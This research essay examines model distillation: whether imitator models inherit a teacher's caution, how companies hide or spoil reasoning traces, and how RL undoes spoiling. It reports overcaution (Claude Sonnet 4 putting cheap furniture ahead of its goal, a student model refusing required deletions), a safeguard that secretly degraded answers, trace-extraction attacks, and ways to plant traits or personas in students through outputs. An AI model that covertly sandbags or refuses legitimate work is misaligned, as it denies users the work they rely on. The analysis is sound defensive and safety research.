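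The evidence supports the claim that student models inherit caution by default, but only for some combinations of teacher and student and only before further training. It doesn't support the same claim for refusals when the harvested data contain only useful answers. Nobody has shown that either caution or refusals are hard to remove. The closest result is the ignorance of models trained on filtered data, but that is neither a refusal nor a disposition, and an imitator doesn't inherit it if its starting model knows more. No experiment has come close to making a model's capability depend on its safety behaviour.

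Researchers could use existing tools to test whether removing caution from a model also reduces its skill. They could apply TamperBench's procedure to a student model that had inherited caution, replacing StrongREJECT with ManagerBench, and search for the attack that lowers harm avoidance most while reducing the student's skill by no more than a tenth. Running the same search on a student of the careless teacher would show whether inheriting caution had made any difference to the attacker.

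## How does carrying safety in traces compare with hiding or spoiling them?

Companies that worry about others copying their models put most of their effort into making copying harder and little into making the copies safer. They hide reasoning traces from customers, and researchers have also proposed spoiling the traces (antidistillation), which means altering the text so that people can still use it but a model trained on it learns little. By the companies' own figures, hiding works well at present, while light spoiling seems to stop working once an imitator adds reinforcement learning. Neither method makes the imitator's model more careful, and hiding removes text that a developer might have used to teach it caution.

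### Hiding the trace

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and withhold the full trace. Imitators kept finding ways to extract the full trace, so both companies tightened their protections in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one of these methods, which used manipulated conversations.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), a two-stage classifier now screens for requests that try to retrieve protected reasoning. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts, and it has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the amount of harvested data fell by around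 90 to 99 percent as a result. The company concedes that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get past the full set of protections, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

How much such a cut helps depends on how much text an imitator needs. A campaign that used to collect 10 million traces would still collect between 100,000 and a million. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, and a model can improve a lot at mathematics from about 1,000 good traces. So a hundredfold cut would hinder copying a model's general ability, but someone who wants one narrow skill might still collect enough traces.

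OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a similar set of defences. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 gives the details in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI trains its models to decline questions that try to extract their reasoning, and classifiers check both what users send and what the model returns, including the values it passes to outside tools. The API also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits a message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

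OpenAI tested these defences with six attacker models that adapted to the target's replies and had only the information that an outside customer has. Attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, with the protections it had at its September release, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The two models differ as well as their protections, so the protections may not explain the whole drop.

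A low attack success rate protects traces better than it protects safeguards in a model's weights, because an imitator needs thousands of successes, while someone stripping refusals from an open model needs only one. At a 54.0% success rate, collecting 100,000 traces takes about 185,000 attempts. At 0.2% it takes 50 million, and OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing. But 0.2% is an average over the attacks in OpenAI's test. Until OpenAI finds out, an imitator who discovers a new method that works half the time needs only 200,000 attempts.

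### What the full trace is worth

OpenAI also measured what an imitator loses by having only summaries of a model's reasoning. A model of the Astra class did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on summaries of the reasoning and one on the exact traces. Both students then received a small amount of RL. The table gives 日本時事新聞's figures for two tests of hacking skill at the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens.

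| Score (%) | Student of summaries | Student of full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on full traces clearly worked better than training on summaries, and OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits how much skill leaks. But the summaries were still quite useful. After RL, the student trained on summaries reached 73% of the full-trace student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro, and on both tests it did better than the full-trace student had done before RL. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary-trained student scored higher on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%.

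### Spoiling the trace

A company that wants to keep showing its traces could try to make them poor training data for imitators. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes the best-known method. The company keeps a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the imitator's, and picks a task, such as mathematics, that it wants students to do badly. For each token its own model might write next, the company estimates how much training on that token would worsen the proxy's performance on that task.

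Let $\phi$ be the proxy's weights, $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on the task, and $p_\phi(a\mid c)$ the probability it gives to token $a$ after the text $c$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that token moves the weights by $\eta\,\nabla\log p_\phi(a\mid c)$, so the loss on the task changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\Delta(a\mid c),\qquad \Delta(a\mid c)=\nabla\ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla\log p_\phi(a\mid c)$$

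A positive $\Delta$ means that the token does harm. The teacher, which would normally choose $a$ with probability $p_T(a\mid c)$, now chooses it with a probability proportional to

$$p_T(a\mid c)\;e^{\lambda\,\Delta(a\mid c)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "hence" 0.4, and their $\Delta$ values are −1 and 2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the probabilities become about 0.25 and 0.75. A reader hardly notices the difference, but a student that trains on many such choices drifts toward doing the task badly.

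Savani and colleagues compared spoiled traces with traces from ordinary random sampling on two sets of mathematics problems. At the same teacher accuracy, students trained on the spoiled traces did much worse. Because the comparison holds teacher accuracy equal, it doesn't show how much accuracy an owner must give up to get useful protection.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) changes the teacher's finished trace rather than its sampling. In the more successful version, an assistant model rewrites the trace under instructions tuned to preserve the meaning while making the text hard to learn from. A less successful version alters the text mathematically to raise a proxy student's loss. Ma and colleagues report that the answers stay correct and that rewriting strongly hinders distillation. A later method, TraceGuard,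 concentrates its changes on the few steps of a trace that most affect what follows. Its creators report that it weakened distillation and kept the text coherent, which competing methods did not.

It isn't publicly known whether any large company spoils its outputs in this way. In February, Anthropic listed countermeasures that included model-level safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation, and these could involve a similar method.

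### What RL repairs

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers test these defences too early. Researchers usually measure the student straight after distillation, but a competitor who wants the best possible model will then train it further with RL. Their experiments support this argument. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

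| Accuracy (%) | Base model | RL only | Distillation only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |

Their explanation is that distillation makes a student more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and RL then makes it solve the problem reliably. If so, the quality of the traces might matter less than one would expect. In an invented example, a base model solves a hard problem in 0.1% of attempts, so only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a right answer, and RL has nothing to reinforce in the others. If clean traces raise the success rate to 4%, the share of groups with a right answer rises to 48%. Spoiled traces that raise the success rate only to 2% still bring that share to 28%, which gives RL plenty to reinforce.

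Javaheri and colleagues spoiled a teacher's traces with antidistillation sampling at three strengths and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on each set. The two weaker settings lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% in relative terms. After distillation, the students trained on these traces were worse than the one trained on clean traces, but after RL they were almost equal to it. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also lowered the teacher's accuracy by 86%, so the student had learned from a very bad teacher. They think even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to accept.

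This is good evidence that light spoiling does no lasting harm to a student. It's weaker evidence that spoiled traces remain valuable, because the student in the experiment gained very little from distillation even with clean traces. In the table, clean traces followed by RL gave Qwen2.5-0.5B only 1.3 points more than RL alone, so spoiling had little benefit to remove. Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 6.2 points, would have been a better choice.

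In a test with Llama, a student trained on only summaries and final answers did worse after distillation than one trained on full traces. After RL, the gap had essentially disappeared on the two harder problem sets. The result was similar when the training material came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, commercial models whose makers return only summaries. Training on summaries sometimes made students forget more of their easier mathematics.

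OpenAI, by contrast, found a gap of 8 to 10 points after RL. Answer length may be one reason the results differ. Javaheri and colleagues limited their models to 2,048 tokens per answer in tests, which is closer to OpenAI's small budget than to its large one. On the small budget, OpenAI's student trained on summaries was ahead on one test. Learning from full traces may mostly teach a model to make good use of long reasoning, and if so, a test with short answers can't detect the advantage. The tasks also differ, since a summary of the solution to a school or competition problem can keep nearly every step, while a summary of hours of work on a software flaw has to drop most of the dead ends and the reasons for abandoning them. OpenAI's RL was also light, and more of it might have narrowed the gap. Finally, Javaheri and colleagues processed the summaries before training on them, whereas OpenAI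 seems to have used them as they were.

The results are therefore compatible, and OpenAI's are probably more relevant to a dangerous skill. Nobody has run the longer test with an imitator who works as hard on the summaries as Javaheri and colleagues did.

Javaheri and colleagues also make a more general argument, which doesn't depend on mathematics or small models. A researcher and an imitator who ask for the same proof need the same steps. If a company removes steps to frustrate the imitator, the researcher loses them too and can switch to a competitor. Any defence that acts on single answers has this problem, unless the company refuses a whole subject, as Anthropic does with much of cybersecurity in Claude Fable. Javaheri and colleagues prefer defences that recognise a campaign from many related requests.

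Writing caution into answers also works on single answers, but it doesn't face the same problem, because the imitator gets every step of the proof and the owner only tries to influence what comes with it.

### Where caution could still travel

A student model can't learn from a trace that its trainer never sees. If an agent's hidden reasoning includes a careful check of who owns a folder, protecting that reasoning better means that fewer models trained to copy the agent will learn the check. Hiding traces therefore conflicts with using them to carry safety behaviour, and the companies that could do either have so far chosen to hide them.

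If traces are hidden or spoiled, an imitator can still learn caution from the visible answers. Tang and Yen's student models picked it up from worked answers to science questions, and the reasons that improved Claude's conduct in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues were in visible text. But an answer is usually much shorter than a trace. If caution affects word choice at 2% of positions, a 5,000-token trace has 100 such positions and a 250-token answer has five. An imitator would need about twenty times as many answers to get the same number of positions, and it has no reason to collect them for the sake of caution.

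A company could also carry safety in the summaries of a model's reasoning, by having an especially cautious model write them and leaving the main model's actions as they are. The model that writes a summary chooses its words, and in *Imprinting* a model that paraphrased a teacher's answers itself influenced the students. No experiment has tested this approach. It would also have a serious drawback, because a summary that sounds more careful than the reasoning behind it would mislead customers who read it to find out how the model reached its decision.

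Much of an agent's caution shows in its actions, even without the reasoning trace. When an agent looks up a folder's owner before clearing space, the transcript contains the command, its result and the next command. Customers need to see these because the commands run on their own machines. A student model trained on many such transcripts can learn to base its next action on the result, even if all the reasoning is removed. Putting caution in actions conflicts less with hiding the reasoning than putting it anywhere else, and actions are also where carelessness does the most harm.

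Spoiling fits less well with carried caution. If a student learns little from a text, it may learn little of the caution in it, and an imitator who notices the problem will rewrite the traces or go to another company. But the mathematics of antidistillation could also be used to teach caution. If $\ell$ measured how badly the proxy does at choosing safe options, a negative $\lambda$ would favour the tokens that make a student more cautious. Aden-Ali and colleagues did something similar when they selected whole responses for a hidden leaning. Ma and colleagues come closer still, because their rewriting can plant a watermark, a signature that later shows up in the student. They report detecting it reliably with no false alarms. An owner can therefore plant at least one chosen trait this way, but caution has to change what the student does under pressure, whereas a watermark only has to be detectable.

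RL should also affect inherited caution and spoiling differently. It corrects whatever lowers the score, and spoiling is designed to damage exactly the skill that an imitator will score. Caution lowers the score only on tasks where it gets in the way of success, so RL on mathematics doesn't directly train the student to be more careless with people's files. Inherited caution would therefore last better than spoiling after some kinds of RL and no better after others. This is a conjecture, because Javaheri and colleagues measured only mathematics. Their complaint about testing too early applies equally to most experiments on inherited caution, including the main results of *Imprinting*.

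### What honest users pay

All of these approaches affect people who aren't copying anything. Anthropic says that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. For a company whose agents send 100,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 100 blocked requests, and Radar Digital reports that Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks. Some developers also had to change their software. 日本時事新聞 describes a related problem for OpenAI's customers. Programs often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and with the newer models this makes the API drop the later reasoning. The model then has to redo the lost reasoning, which adds time and expense and can make the answer worse. OpenAI's own tool for shortening conversations avoids this. OpenAI hasn't published how often its defences block legitimate requests.

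Hiding traces also has a safety drawback. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. He writes that the trace isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, and someone who sees it can step in before the agent destroys something. This is a strong objection, because a defence against careless copies shouldn't make the original model harder to supervise. Rewritten traces have a milder form of the same problem, since customers can read them but they are no longer quite what the model wrote.

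Caution in the answers is no drawback for customers who wanted a careful model anyway. It becomes a serious drawback when the model protects things that don't matter, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it put cheap furniture ahead of its goal in most of ManagerBench's control scenarios.

Carrying safety in traces also causes problems for authorised distillers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for distillation. Suppose one of these customers distils a small agent to close expired accounts. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the control student usually chose a reversible action even when the task called for deletion. An agent with that habit would be useless for this job, and the customer would find nothing wrong in the training data because each answer looks correct. A company could offer such customers a less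 cautious teacher, or preference pairs that train the habit away, but it would first have to tell them about the habit.

### Shaping other people's models in secret

Someone who copies a model in breach of its terms has a weak claim to clean training data. OpenAI's revised terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, even just to grade or filter data, so an imitator can't say it relied on a promise that the outputs would be clean. A company also doesn't deceive anyone by selling a cautious model that gives cautious answers, because any caution that student models pick up from those answers is a real trait of the original model.

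It's different when a company secretly changes its outputs specifically to affect student models. The people most exposed are the users of those models, who may never have heard of the original and haven't broken any terms of service. Spoiling traces is harder to defend than planting caution in them. If spoiling works, the student model is worse at mathematics than it appears, and it may end up in a hospital's dosing software. Planted caution is less likely to hurt anyone, but it can still make an agent fail at a task that someone depends on.

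Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what a company has planted. The methods that might make a student model careful would work as well for giving it a political opinion or a preference for the company's own products. Aden-Ali and colleagues used their method to give students the persona of an evil ruler. A company that claims the right to shape other people's models without saying how is asking people to trust that it won't misuse these methods.

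The nearest public precedent is a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic apologised for it in June 2026. As far as its published statements show, the safeguard had nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's reasons for the secrecy, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), were that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic decided that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should know which safeguards apply to them and why. It made the safeguard visible, so flagged requests now openly go to an older model.

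The argument for secrecy is even weaker when the trait is caution. An imitator who is indifferent to safety won't look for it even if the company announces it, and one who wants to remove it will test for it anyway. Secrecy therefore protects the trait mainly from imitators who would remove it if they knew about it but wouldn't think to check. A company could publish the dispositions it tries to pass on through its outputs without listing the words that carry them. The customer who needs an agent to close accounts would then know what to test for before deploying it.
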